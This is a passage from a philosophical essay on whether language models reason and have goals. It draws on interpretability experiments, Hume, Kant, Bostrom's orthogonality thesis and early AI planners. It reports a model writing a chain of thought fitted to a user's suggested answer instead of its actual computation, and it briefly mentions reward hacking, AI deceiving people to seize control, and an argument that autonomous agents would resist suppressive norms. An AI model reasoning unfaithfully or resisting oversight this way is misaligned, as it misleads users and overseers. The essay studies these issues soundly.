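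This is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the extra checking caused the improvement, because the intervention changed the network's activity as well as the text. In the paper's own statistical model, checking and similar habits account for only about a fifth of the effect.

A training experiment gives better evidence about the text. Kim and colleagues first trained two copies of a small model on worked solutions to the same problems, with the same correct answers. One copy saw the solutions written as dialogues and the other saw them as monologues. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. After 40 rounds, the dialogue copy got about 38 per cent of the games right and the monologue copy 28 per cent. In another small model, the scores after 150 rounds were 40 per cent with dialogues and about 18 per cent with monologues. In a different version of the abstract,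 Kim and colleagues add that dialogues sped up learning compared with training on answers alone, even when the dialogues led to wrong solutions.

So the models seem to learn from these examples to suggest something, doubt it and try something else. This procedure can be useful even if a particular example goes wrong. The phrase "society of thought" is a more speculative description of the same behaviour. Another language model counted the voices in each chain, and a person arguing with himself on paper would also seem to have several. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the model simulates a group or a single mind that imagines one.

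### A step between Dallas and Austin

Language models can also take intermediate steps without writing them down. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

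To find out, the researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the network. It breaks the network's activity into features, patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how the features influenced one another and found a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Then they tested the path in the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the "capital" features instead, it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

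The Sacramento result is hard to explain if the model had only memorised the sentence. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, yet the answer changed to match the altered middle step. But Lindsey and colleagues also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well as the two steps.

They found planning in the same model. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose words that would lead up to "habit" instead. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. They saw signs of planning in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their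 method missed it.

### When the written account is wrong

Researchers can use the same method to compare what a model writes with what happens inside it. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95. One path in the network estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together these gave 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They suggest that the model learnt to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learnt to add in a separate way.

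That explanation came after the answer, but a chain of thought written before the answer can be misleading too. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, though it can't calculate that cosine directly. The user said he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, then multiplied by 5 to get 4. Inside the network, it had got the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the answer the user suggested, the model's written steps changed to match.

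In an easier problem the model needed the square root of 0.64, and the researchers could see it computing the square root of 64. It reached the right result whatever the user suggested. The two written solutions look equally plausible, but the model's working led to the answer only in the easier problem.

These cases show what can happen inside a model, but they don't show how often it happens. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

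### Spiders, ants and unspoken words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, another team at Anthropic, tested internal steps on a larger scale in newer models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for representations that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which direction in the network's activity makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to produce that word immediately or later.

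Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers. When they replaced it with the direction for "ant" and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

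The model seems to have used the animal to find the number. Exchanging the animals could instead have inserted the new answer directly, if the direction for "ant" already contained a little of "6". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by also exchanging the answers themselves. If that were the explanation, both exchanges should have worked at the same depth in the network, but exchanging the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier.

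They also found that when Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 came to the top in that order, in successively later layers. A model can therefore do several steps in a single pass, as the cup puzzle suggests, where the layers are enough for a short list of swaps.

A representation would be more useful for reasoning if the model could use it in many ways. When the researchers replaced the model's representation of France with that of China, the model answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

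Some tasks don't depend on these representations. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and asked for a famous author who wrote in the same language, and it named Gabriel García Márquez. When they replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French", it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish despite the same replacement. The model evidently had other information about the language, which it could use to continue the passage but not to answer the question about authors.

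Gurnee and colleagues describe their method as approximate and incomplete. It finds only concepts that the model can express in a single token, so it may miss a step that has no one-word name. Some of the failures with numbers may also come from the method rather than the model.

### Which accounts of reasoning the findings favour

The findings best fit accounts such as Wright's, on which a thinker can infer without holding a view about what supports what. In the Dallas and spider experiments, when researchers changed an intermediate step, the model gave the answer that followed from the new step, as we would expect if it used the step as a premise. The cosine example doesn't count as inference on this view, because the answer came first and the model found a step to fit it. A defender of Wright would still have to show that a model can accept a premise, since a state that causes the right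 answer isn't necessarily a belief.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of inference requires a rule that works whatever the subject, and the evidence for one is partial. The results on the questions about France and China come close, because several operations can use the same internal representation and also work on another country. But the exchanges often failed, and looking up a capital isn't a rule of logic. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin also looks more like the associations that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum contrast with inference.

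None of these experiments supports Boghossian's taking condition, because none of them isolated and changed a model's view of which claims support which. The addition example shows that a model's statement about how it reached an answer may describe a method it never used. Brandom's account is mostly unaffected, because it concerns whether a speaker can defend a claim with reasons, and those needn't be the reasons that originally led him to it.

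Kempt and Lavie are right that a model's own output can help it reason, and the cup puzzle shows how. But a convincing chain of thought isn't enough to show that the model reasoned in the way it describes. Højer goes too far when he says that what people call reasoning in language models is strictly a feature of their output's format. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote nothing about Texas before it answered "Austin", yet changing Texas to California inside the network changed the answer.

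## Does the ability to reason bring goals with it?

A model can work out that Austin is the capital of Texas without wanting anything. But people usually reason about things they care about, so it is natural to expect a machine that reasons to care about something too. Philosophers were arguing about the connection between reasoning and wanting long before computers existed, mostly by asking whether reasoning alone can move a person to act.

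### Hume's argument

In 1739 David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a short section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, argued that it can't. He was attacking the idea that reason and passion fight for control of the mind and that reason ought to win, which Mattey, in notes on *Of the influencing motives of the will*, traces back at least as far as Plato's *Republic*. By "passions" Hume meant desires and aversions as well as emotions. His argument has five steps:

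1. All reasoning is about either relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or causes and effects.
2. Mathematics alone moves nobody. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know how much will pay his debt.
3. Knowing about causes and effects moves nobody either. If a man is indifferent to both the cause and the effect, learning that one produces the other won't make him do anything.
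4. So reason alone never produces an action.
5. Only a contrary impulse can hold back a passion. Since reason has no impulse of its own, it can't hold one back.

Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". On this view, when a woman takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry, her reasoning about the clouds only directs that desire towards the umbrella.

Hume argued that reason can't condemn a passion, because a passion doesn't represent anything and so can't be false. On his view, we can call a desire unreasonable only when it rests on a mistake about what exists or how to get what we want. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious will stop longing for it when he learns that it isn't. Without such a mistake, Hume wrote, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

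Hume goes too far in saying that anger no more refers to anything beyond itself than thirst or height does, because people are angry *at* someone, *about* something. His modern followers make a better case. They hold that someone whose beliefs don't fit the world should change the beliefs, while someone whose desires don't fit it should change the world (explained in an Oxford University Press blog post, 2015). Elizabeth Anscombe, who was not a follower of Hume, illustrated a similar difference in her book *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the shopping, the list is wrong, but if the shopper's own list doesn't match, he has bought the wrong things.

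Critics of Hume can object that people often seem to act on reason against their desires, for instance when they go to the dentist. Hume answered that some passions, such as the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. That is plausible in many cases, but it makes his theory hard to test, because a defender can always suppose a calm passion that nobody noticed. Critics can also reject his first step by arguing that people can reason about what is worth wanting, in which case Hume has left out the reasoning most likely to move them.

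### The tortoise and the umbrella

In Lewis Carroll's regress, a tortoise accepts every premise of an argument but never draws the conclusion. Simon Blackburn's *Practical Tortoise Raising* (1995) adapts the regress to reasoning about what to do. Suppose the tortoise wants to stay dry and agrees that he will get wet unless he takes an umbrella, but he doesn't take one. Achilles points out that he therefore ought to take one. The tortoise agrees but stays where he is. Achilles adds that anyone who ought to do something has a reason to do it. The tortoise accepts this too and still doesn't move.

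Blackburn concludes that facts and reason can't settle what someone does without something extra that neither controls. *La logique peut-elle mouvoir l'esprit?* (2010) similarly concludes about both regresses that no norm can by itself "make the mind move". It calls this conclusion Humean but doesn't deny that rules such as modus ponens tell us how we ought to reason.

The essay *Created Already In Motion* applies the idea to minds in general, using the made-up word "fuzzle". A mind might believe that there is a toddler on the train tracks and that pulling a toddler off the tracks is fuzzle, and still do nothing. To act, it also needs a process that passes whatever it believes is fuzzle to the system that controls its actions. Adding a description of this process as another belief wouldn't help, because the mind would then need a process for acting on that belief.

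The regress is a good argument that premises alone don't produce action, but it doesn't prove Hume right about desire. Carroll's tortoise shows that people must at some point simply draw a conclusion, not that they need a desire to draw it. Similarly, a critic of Hume can say that a rational person simply does what she judges she ought to do, and that this disposition is part of her reason. Hume would call the same disposition a passion. Whoever is right, a machine that has the beliefs but lacks the disposition won't act on them.

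### Conclusions that are actions

Aristotle held that practical reasoning ends in an action. In *On the Motion of Animals*, a man reasons that he needs a covering and that a cloak is a covering, so he needs a cloak. He has to make what he needs, so unless something prevents him, he starts making a cloak, with no further step between the reasoning and the action.

Anscombe revived this view. *The Practicality of Practical Inference* (Small, 2022) quotes her complaint that people commonly take practical reasoning to be just ordinary reasoning with a conclusion like "I ought to do such-and-such". On her account, a practical reasoner starts from something he wants and works out how to get it. Someone who only concludes that he ought to take an umbrella has formed an opinion. So the tortoise who agrees with everything and stays put has been doing theoretical reasoning about what to do.

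The view that practical reasoning ends in action has trouble explaining people who decide to do something and then get distracted or lose their nerve. Many philosophers therefore say that practical reasoning ends in an intention, which a person can have without acting on it.

Aristotle and Anscombe disagree less with Hume about where goals come from than they seem to. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that thought leads to action only when it is directed at an end. If practical reasoning always starts from something the reasoner wants, then every practical reasoner has goals. But a machine could still be excellent at theoretical reasoning, however difficult, without having any goals.

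### Reason as a judge of ends

Immanuel Kant gave reason a bigger role. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a man who needs money and considers promising to repay a loan, though he knows he never can. By reasoning about means, the man might conclude that the lie will work. Kant thinks that reasoning also involves considering whether he could want everyone to act on the same policy. He couldn't, because nobody would then believe such promises and the lie would be useless. Kant concludes that the plan is contrary to reason, however much the man wants the money, and that understanding this can itself move him to abandon the plan.

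In *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), Christine Korsgaard argued that Hume's doubt about whether reason can move people depends on an earlier assumption that reason applies only to facts and means, which already rules out its giving people ends. If some principles of reason do apply to ends, she argued, they will move people to the extent that those people are rational.

Korsgaard didn't mean that people always act on such principles. Rage, grief or depression can stop someone from doing so, just as they can stop him from taking an obvious means to something he wants. A depressed man may want to see a friend, know that he only has to call, and still not call. Nobody concludes from this that reason has no bearing on means, so his failure to act on a moral principle doesn't show that reason has no bearing on ends.

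This is a good answer to the argument from motivation, but Kantians still have to prove that such principles exist. Kant's test about universal policies isn't enough, because a being that cared only about stamps could consistently want everyone to collect stamps, even if doing so harmed them. To rule this out, Kant relies on another principle, that we must never treat people merely as means, and his critics doubt that reason alone requires it.

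Sasha Mudd, a philosophy professor, applied the Kantian view to AI in a 2026 essay for the magazine Aeon. Science and Culture quotes her account of a lecture in which a computer scientist said that language models optimise, improve at it with experience, and are therefore intelligent. Mudd objects that people also use reason to judge whether a goal is "worthy of us in the first place". She says that a mechanical being is driven by its prior states, while a rational being can act for the sake of a future it has imagined, such as a repaired friendship or a reformed law. She worries that if intelligence is only optimisation, the future belongs to systems that achieve their goals ever more efficiently.

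Mudd is right that choosing good means differs from judging ends, and that defining intelligence as optimisation leaves out the second ability. Her contrast between people and mechanical beings is less convincing, because human brains have prior states too. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that people consist of mindless cells, so if people can choose freely, being mechanical can't by itself rule out choice. He would ask whether the best explanation of a system treats it as an agent that acts on beliefs and desires, has alternatives, and controls what it does.

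The philosopher Yuk Hui holds a stricter view than Mudd. According to Erasmus University's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui*, he thinks machines by definition cannot have moral autonomy in Kant's sense, because they always follow rules that someone else imposed. But Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, notes that engineers write the algorithm that trains a language model, not the concepts and rules the model ends up with. Children also get their first rules from other people, and we don't conclude that they can never think for themselves. Another essay in Aeon agrees with Kant and Hegel that freedom makes people unique, but proposes to break freedom into its component parts, which leaves open whether a machine could have them.

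If Kant is right, a being with the full power of reason can examine its goals and reject them. It doesn't follow that every system that proves theorems has this power. The Kantian view therefore doesn't support the alarming argument, which works only if good reasoning of any kind produces goals.

### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that "more or less any level of intelligence" in a machine could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". He called this the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A system with the goal of becoming less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system may be unable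 to represent a complicated goal.

Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The example sounds silly, but standard decision theory makes it easy to see how such a machine could exist. The theory scores each possible action a by

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome. The sum covers all outcomes, and the agent picks the action with the highest total.

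Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6. A woman who likes to be dry rates staying dry with her hands free at 10, staying dry with an umbrella at 8, and getting wet at 0. Taking the umbrella scores 8 and leaving it scores 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. Another woman loves the rain. She rates getting wet at 10 and staying dry at 0, so taking the umbrella scores 0, leaving it scores 0.6 × 10 = 6, and she leaves it at home. The women reason equally well from the same forecast. A better forecast would help each get what she wants, but it wouldn't make them want the same thing.

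If Hume is right that reason only serves desires, the thesis follows easily. Bostrom argues that it could be true even if Hume is wrong. Even if some beliefs, such as moral ones, can motivate an agent by themselves, a strong enough desire could override them. An intelligent machine might also never acquire those beliefs. Or its mind might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as a belief or a desire, yet it might still steer the world towards some outcome. The first reply is the most persuasive because people already behave this way, as when an addict sincerely believes he ought to stop but carries on.

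Anscombe would have objected to the paperclips for a different reason. She imagined someone who says he wants a saucer of mud, but has no purpose for it and sees nothing good about having it. She thought we couldn't make sense of this as wanting. Perhaps she was right about the word "want", but a machine that reliably turned everything into paperclips would still have paperclips as its behavioural goal.

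The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. It is an argument against the belief that a very intelligent machine would have to be wise or kind. It doesn't address which goals training is likely to produce, or whether better reasoning gives a system new goals, so it doesn't support the popular claim that machines will acquire aims of their own as they get smarter.

### One word, two kinds of intelligence

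Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022) that the usual case for extinction by AI uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it. They say this premise requires *general* intelligence, the broad ability that people have, while the second premise, the orthogonality thesis, requires *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

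General intelligence includes the ability to think about goals, and people sometimes give up a goal after thinking about it. A machine that surpassed people in every respect could presumably ask whether making paperclips was worth it. A machine that couldn't ask this would lack an important human ability, so we can't assume it would outwit humanity. Müller and Cannon conclude that the argument either changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through or has a false premise. They accept that instrumental AI could still do great damage if people design or use it badly.

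The charge is fair against anyone who takes both premises for granted. But a defender could use the instrumental sense throughout. To take control from people, a machine would need to predict what they will do, make plans, and perhaps persuade or deceive them, which are all instrumental skills. It could also think about its goal without giving it up, just as a swindler may understand moral philosophy very well and even use it to win people's trust. The defender still has to show that a machine could become good enough at all these skills without also becoming inclined to revise its goals, which nobody has proved or disproved.

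### Would a good enough reasoner be good?

Some people hope that a machine with good enough reasoning would discover that it ought to treat people well, and then do so. Sekatskaya calls this "natural alignment". It might happen because there are moral truths that any good reasoner can discover, or because different kinds of intelligent beings tend to evolve similar moralities.

The hope that moral truths will give a good reasoner good goals combines two claims. The first is that a good enough reasoner would *recognise* moral truths. This is plausible if such truths exist and people can find them by reasoning, as they find mathematical truths, but philosophers disagree about whether they exist. The second is that the reasoner would *follow* them. Some support for this comes from the fact that people who sincerely judge something to be wrong usually feel at least some pressure not to do it.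 If a man said that eating meat was terribly wrong while ordering a steak without hesitation, his friends would doubt that he meant it.

The usual counterexample is the amoralist, who understands what morality requires and doesn't care. Defenders of the claim reply that he only uses moral words to report what other people think, or that he isn't fully rational. Korsgaard could give the second answer, since she says that people are moved by reasons insofar as they are rational. But if being rational includes being moved by moral reasons, then brilliance at mathematics and planning doesn't show that a machine is rational. Bostrom similarly replies that a paperclip maximiser could be extremely good at making paperclips even if it wouldn't count as fully rational in some richer sense of the word.

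Sekatskaya thinks natural alignment is possible but won't work while people try to control AI systems by force. She argues that an autonomous agent will not willingly follow norms that others use to suppress its autonomy. This worry is strange if moral truths motivate every good reasoner, because a machine should then follow them even when people treat it badly. The worry makes more sense if an agent's other interests can outweigh its moral beliefs, but accepting that comes close to accepting Bostrom's thesis.

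### Values that evolved with intelligence

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that Bostrom is wrong to separate intelligence from goals. He defines values as systematic preferences, or criteria for consistently ranking some options above others, and traces them to the needs of living things. Organisms have to keep rebuilding themselves or die. A thirsty animal, unlike a river that is drying up, will travel a long way to find water. Natural selection has favoured organisms that rebuild themselves well, and has given them internal signals that stand in for selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the berry can poison it.

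Language models have no such needs. Heylighen says they produce things for others and their goals come from users' prompts, so they have no drive of their own to survive, dominate or compete. But they learn from human writing, and he thinks they absorb human values from it along with knowledge. These values help a model focus on what is relevant. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

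He also argues that separating intelligence from values would cripple any intelligence, because it would have no way to decide what to ignore. AI researchers call this the frame problem. A realistic decision involves a huge number of interacting factors. Just 24 yes-or-no factors have 16,777,216 combinations, and 50 have more than a thousand trillion. No computer could evaluate every possibility that matters in the real world, so nobody can write a utility function, the U in the formula above, that covers them all.

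The frame problem is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build an agent that calculates expected utility over everything, but an agent can pursue a goal without doing this. A chess program can't examine every possible game, so it estimates how good positions are and looks only at promising moves, and it still beats the best human players. Heylighen himself describes reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to raise its score. Such a system pursues a badly chosen goal effectively without a complete account of what matters.

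Knowing about values is also different from having them. A model needs to know that people dislike pain to write a good story or a sensible letter of condolence, but a torturer needs to know it too. Heylighen is probably right that any system must treat some things as more relevant than others, but what is relevant depends on the system's goal, which could be making paperclips. His account of evolution explains why living things have goals, but to show that nothing else could have them, he would need to rule out other sources, such as training.

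His argument works much better against the alarming one. An animal's desire to survive has a history that a language model doesn't share, so we can't assume a model wants to survive just because it reasons as well as people do. Anyone who thinks it does needs evidence of another source for that desire, such as imitation of human writing or the usefulness of survival for other goals.

### Reasons without action

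If you ask a chatbot whether to take an umbrella, it may weigh the forecast, your dislike of getting wet and the nuisance of carrying one, and conclude that you should. It has analysed your reasons at least as well as most people would, but it does nothing to get you the umbrella. If someone connects the same model to a robot and instructs it to carry out its own recommendations, the same answer could lead to the robot bringing you the umbrella.

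This is the clearest evidence that reasoning and acting can be linked in one system and not in another. In *Created Already In Motion*'s terms, the chatbot has the belief about what is fuzzle but nothing that sends that belief to an action system. Such a case would have been hard to find before computers, because every creature that could discuss reasons at length also had a body and desires, so Hume had to rely on argument to separate reasoning from desire. Engineers can now separate a reasoner from its means of acting by leaving out some code.

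Anscombe could reply that the chatbot never did any practical reasoning, because its conclusion was a belief about what *you* should do. If she is right, the example doesn't count against the view that practical reasoning ends in action, but it still shows that a machine can be very good at reasoning *about* practical matters without doing any practical reasoning.

The example also doesn't prove that the chatbot has no goals. People who are completely paralysed or locked in a cell may still want things badly, and we infer their goals from other evidence, such as what they did before or what they do when they get the chance. So we can learn little from a passive model's inaction about what it would do if it could act.

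### Choosing what to work out next

Reasoning is also an activity with an aim. If it rained last night, it follows that it rained last night or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could replace the one about the moon. These inferences are valid, but nobody bothers to make them. The philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out in *Change in View* (1986) that people have good reason not to clutter their minds with trivial consequences of what they believe. A reasoner therefore needs something besides logic to decide which conclusions are worth drawing.

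Reasoning usually aims to answer a question. Newell, Shaw and Simon's 1956 program searched for a proof by working backwards from the theorem, looking for something it could prove that would lead to it, rather than deriving consequences at random. Reasoning models also switch approaches when one isn't working. Someone who knows that a model is trying to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 can predict that it will reject a calculation that gives 31 and keep looking. If a behavioural goal is defined as the outcome that best explains what a system does, finding the answer is one.

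*Constructivism and particularism* suggests that theoretical reasoning may be a kind of practical reasoning, because it is reasoning about what to do with our beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Account of Reason* quotes Kant's remark that "the law of reason to seek unity is necessary" if there is to be reason at all. On his view, someone who reasons is always trying to fit what she knows into a single system. If so, reasoning brings at least one goal with it.

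A reasoner can't choose every step by reasoning about which step to take, because it would have to reason about how to make each choice and would never begin. At some point it must turn to one thing rather than another without reasoning about the choice. In a person, this may come from curiosity, which Hume discusses in the *Treatise* as the love of truth. He compares philosophy to hunting, where people become absorbed in catching something they wouldn't have bothered to buy. In a reasoning model, it comes from habits that training has strengthened and from the question in the prompt.

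The goal of answering a question is also much narrower than the goals that worry people about AI, because a reasoner can achieve it without changing anything outside itself. Someone can want to know whether it will rain tomorrow without wanting it to stay dry, and she has what she wants once she knows, even if the answer is yes. A system could likewise pursue answers very persistently and have no preference about the weather. But some questions require action, such as running an experiment or searching someone's files, and a system that can act may do these things to get its answer.

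## What must be added to reasoning before a system can act?

A chatbot can conclude that you should take an umbrella and do nothing more, because nothing connects its conclusions to actions. Engineers have worked on that connection since the 1950s. Their early designs were too simple for the real world, but that simplicity makes it easier to see what a system needs besides reasoning.

### Conclusions that are commands

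*Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which people could improve by telling it things instead of rewriting it. The program would store facts as sentences of logic and deduce further sentences from them. If it deduced a command, it would carry the command out.

In his example, a man is sitting at his desk at home and needs to get to the airport. Most of the premises are about where things are and where one can walk or drive. Another premise sets the goal:

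want(at(I, airport))

The last premise leads to action. It says, roughly, that if doing y and then z in the present situation would bring about w, and w is wanted, then do(y). Walking to the car and then driving would get the man to the airport, so the program deduces

do(go(desk, car, walking))

and this starts the action.

Blackburn's tortoise could accept all these premises and still not move. The Advice Taker would act because it also has a routine, separate from its premises, that carries out commands.

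In the *Discussion of the Paper* that followed McCarthy's 1958 talk, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the proposal half-baked and objected that the command to walk to the car doesn't follow, because the man could take a taxi or cancel his flight. This exposes a gap in McCarthy's rule, which is to start any plan that would work. If a taxi would also get the man to the airport, the program can deduce both a command to walk to the car and a command to phone for a taxi, and it has no way to choose between them.

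McCarthy replied that he meant the example as an aid to thinking about such reasoning, not as a practical problem. He added that the program was supposed to deduce only the command to walk to the car, and that nobody could "deduce one's way to the airport". The car may not start, however good the reasoning, so after acting, the system also has to find out what happened.

### A plan to fetch an umbrella

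In the same years, Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver used means–ends analysis. The program compared the present situation with the goal and searched for an action that would remove a difference between them. If it couldn't take that action yet, making the action possible became its next goal.

Cordell Green used theorem proving instead. In 1969 he described a program that proved that some sequence of actions would lead to the goal, and the proof specified the actions. Two years later Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson combined the two approaches in STRIPS, a planner for the robot Shakey. Shakey was a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute that moved between rooms and pushed boxes.

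STRIPS describes an action by what must be true before it, what it makes false and what it makes true. Suppose that you are in the kitchen and a robot of this kind has to bring you an umbrella from the hall. It has two actions:

| Action | Must be true first | Becomes false | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from X to Y | Robot in X | Robot in X | Robot in Y |
| Carry umbrella from X to Y | Robot in X, umbrella in X | Robot in X, umbrella in X | Robot in Y, umbrella in Y |

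At the start, the robot is in the kitchen and the umbrella is in the hall. The goal is "umbrella in kitchen". The planner works backwards:

1. Carrying the umbrella from the hall to the kitchen would achieve the goal.
2. For that, the umbrella must be in the hall, which it is, and the robot must be in the hall, which it isn't. "Robot in hall" becomes a subgoal.
3. Going from the kitchen to the hall would achieve the subgoal, and the robot can do that now.

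The plan is therefore to go to the hall and carry the umbrella back. Nobody told the robot to visit the hall, so "robot in hall" is a very simple instrumental goal.

### Which facts matter?

The plan depends on the umbrella staying in the hall while the robot travels there. In Green's system this doesn't follow from a description of the robot's movement, so someone has to add that moving the robot doesn't move the umbrella, that it doesn't change the umbrella's colour, and so on. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, there could be up to 100,000 such statements. This was the original frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named in 1969.

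STRIPS avoids the problem by treating everything not on an action's lists as unchanged. This works as long as whoever writes the lists thinks of every side effect. In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story about three robots to show how hard that is.

The first robot learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knows this, but it doesn't work out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along, and the bomb explodes.

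The first robot's designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its plans. The bomb goes off just after the robot has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The designers then teach a third robot to tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant consequences and ignoring each one, until the bomb goes off.

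Logicians have since found compact ways to state that most things stay the same. Dennett's version of the problem, which Heylighen also relies on, is harder because the robot has to notice the few things that matter without examining everything else. Bar-Hillel raised the same difficulty in 1958, when he doubted that any program could sort all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant for any given problem.

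Language models learn from human writing instead of going through such a list, and people who write about moving a wagon with a bomb on it tend to mention the bomb. This lets models handle many everyday situations that earlier planners couldn't, but it can fail, as it did when o1-mini subtracted the small kiwis.

### Acting without reasoning

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded that the approach behind robots like Shakey was wrong. According to *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), he believed that intelligence is situated in the world rather than in theorems, and that intelligent behaviour develops through interaction with an environment.

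Brooks built robots out of layers of simple behaviours, all running at once. In a robot called Allen, the lowest layer made the robot move away from anything that came too close, another made it wander randomly, and a third made it head for distant places. Allen had no map or other stored description of the room, and no plan. Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so it didn't need to represent the object as a can.

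These robots act and do useful things but do not reason, according to most philosophical accounts of reasoning. Together with the chatbot that recommends an umbrella, they show that neither reasoning nor acting requires the other.

Lassiter and Bent, however, cite the criticism that a purely reactive agent, which acts without plans, can cope only with situations its designers considered in advance. Herbert could collect cans, but it could not have followed an instruction such as "collect the cans before Friday's party unless there is a meeting on". Many researchers therefore combined fast reactions with slower planning.

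### Beliefs, desires and intentions

One influential way to organise such a system came from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in 1987 that an intention is more than a strong desire. A woman who has decided to drive to the airport stops comparing driving with taking a taxi and starts thinking about parking. Her intention settles how she will get there and limits the options she considers for the next question.

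Engineers turned this into the belief–desire–intention design. The program keeps a record of how things are (its beliefs), a list of outcomes to bring about (its desires) and a smaller set of plans it has committed to (its intentions). It updates its beliefs, considers its options, commits to one, takes the next step and checks the result. This design partly answers Bar-Hillel's question about the taxi, because the program chooses once and reconsiders only if something relevant changes, such as the car failing to start.

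How often a system should reconsider its plans depends on how quickly its surroundings change. In simulations in 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff found that programs that stuck to their plans did better when the world changed slowly, while programs that reconsidered often did better when it changed quickly.

People disagree about whether such records really are beliefs and desires. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, define agency as action caused by beliefs and desires, and think a program can meet this definition. In their designs, beliefs and preferences determine a policy, which determines an action. Some actions serve only to gain information. For example, an agent in a T-shaped maze can find cheese in one arm and get an electric shock in the other, but it can first go and look at a cue.

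In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) ask whether a system interacts with its environment, works without direct control, adapts and behaves in a goal-directed way. They leave out mental states, which makes their approach more useful for predicting what a system will do, because an observer can check these conditions without first settling what a belief is.

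### An AI agent books a trip

Today's AI agents combine a language model with a scaffold, the software that carries out the model's outputs. Suppose that a woman in London asks one to book her a return train to Edinburgh next weekend for under £150 and put it in her calendar. The work might go like this:

1. The scaffold assembles a text for the model. It contains the developer's instructions, the woman's request, the date and descriptions of the available tools, which can read and edit her calendar, search for trains and buy tickets.
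2. The model writes a short chain of thought, followed by a command to read the calendar. So far the command is only text.
3. The scaffold recognises the command, checks that it is allowed, reads the calendar and adds the result to the text. The woman has a meeting until five on Friday.
4. The model writes a command to search for trains after six. The scaffold runs the search and adds the list. The six o'clock train costs £88, the seven o'clock costs £64, and the best return on Sunday costs £70.
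5. The earlier train would bring the total to £158, which is too much. The model writes a command to buy the later one, for a total of £134.
6. The developer has set the scaffold to ask before it spends money. It shows the woman the tickets, she approves, and it sends her card details, which the model never receives.
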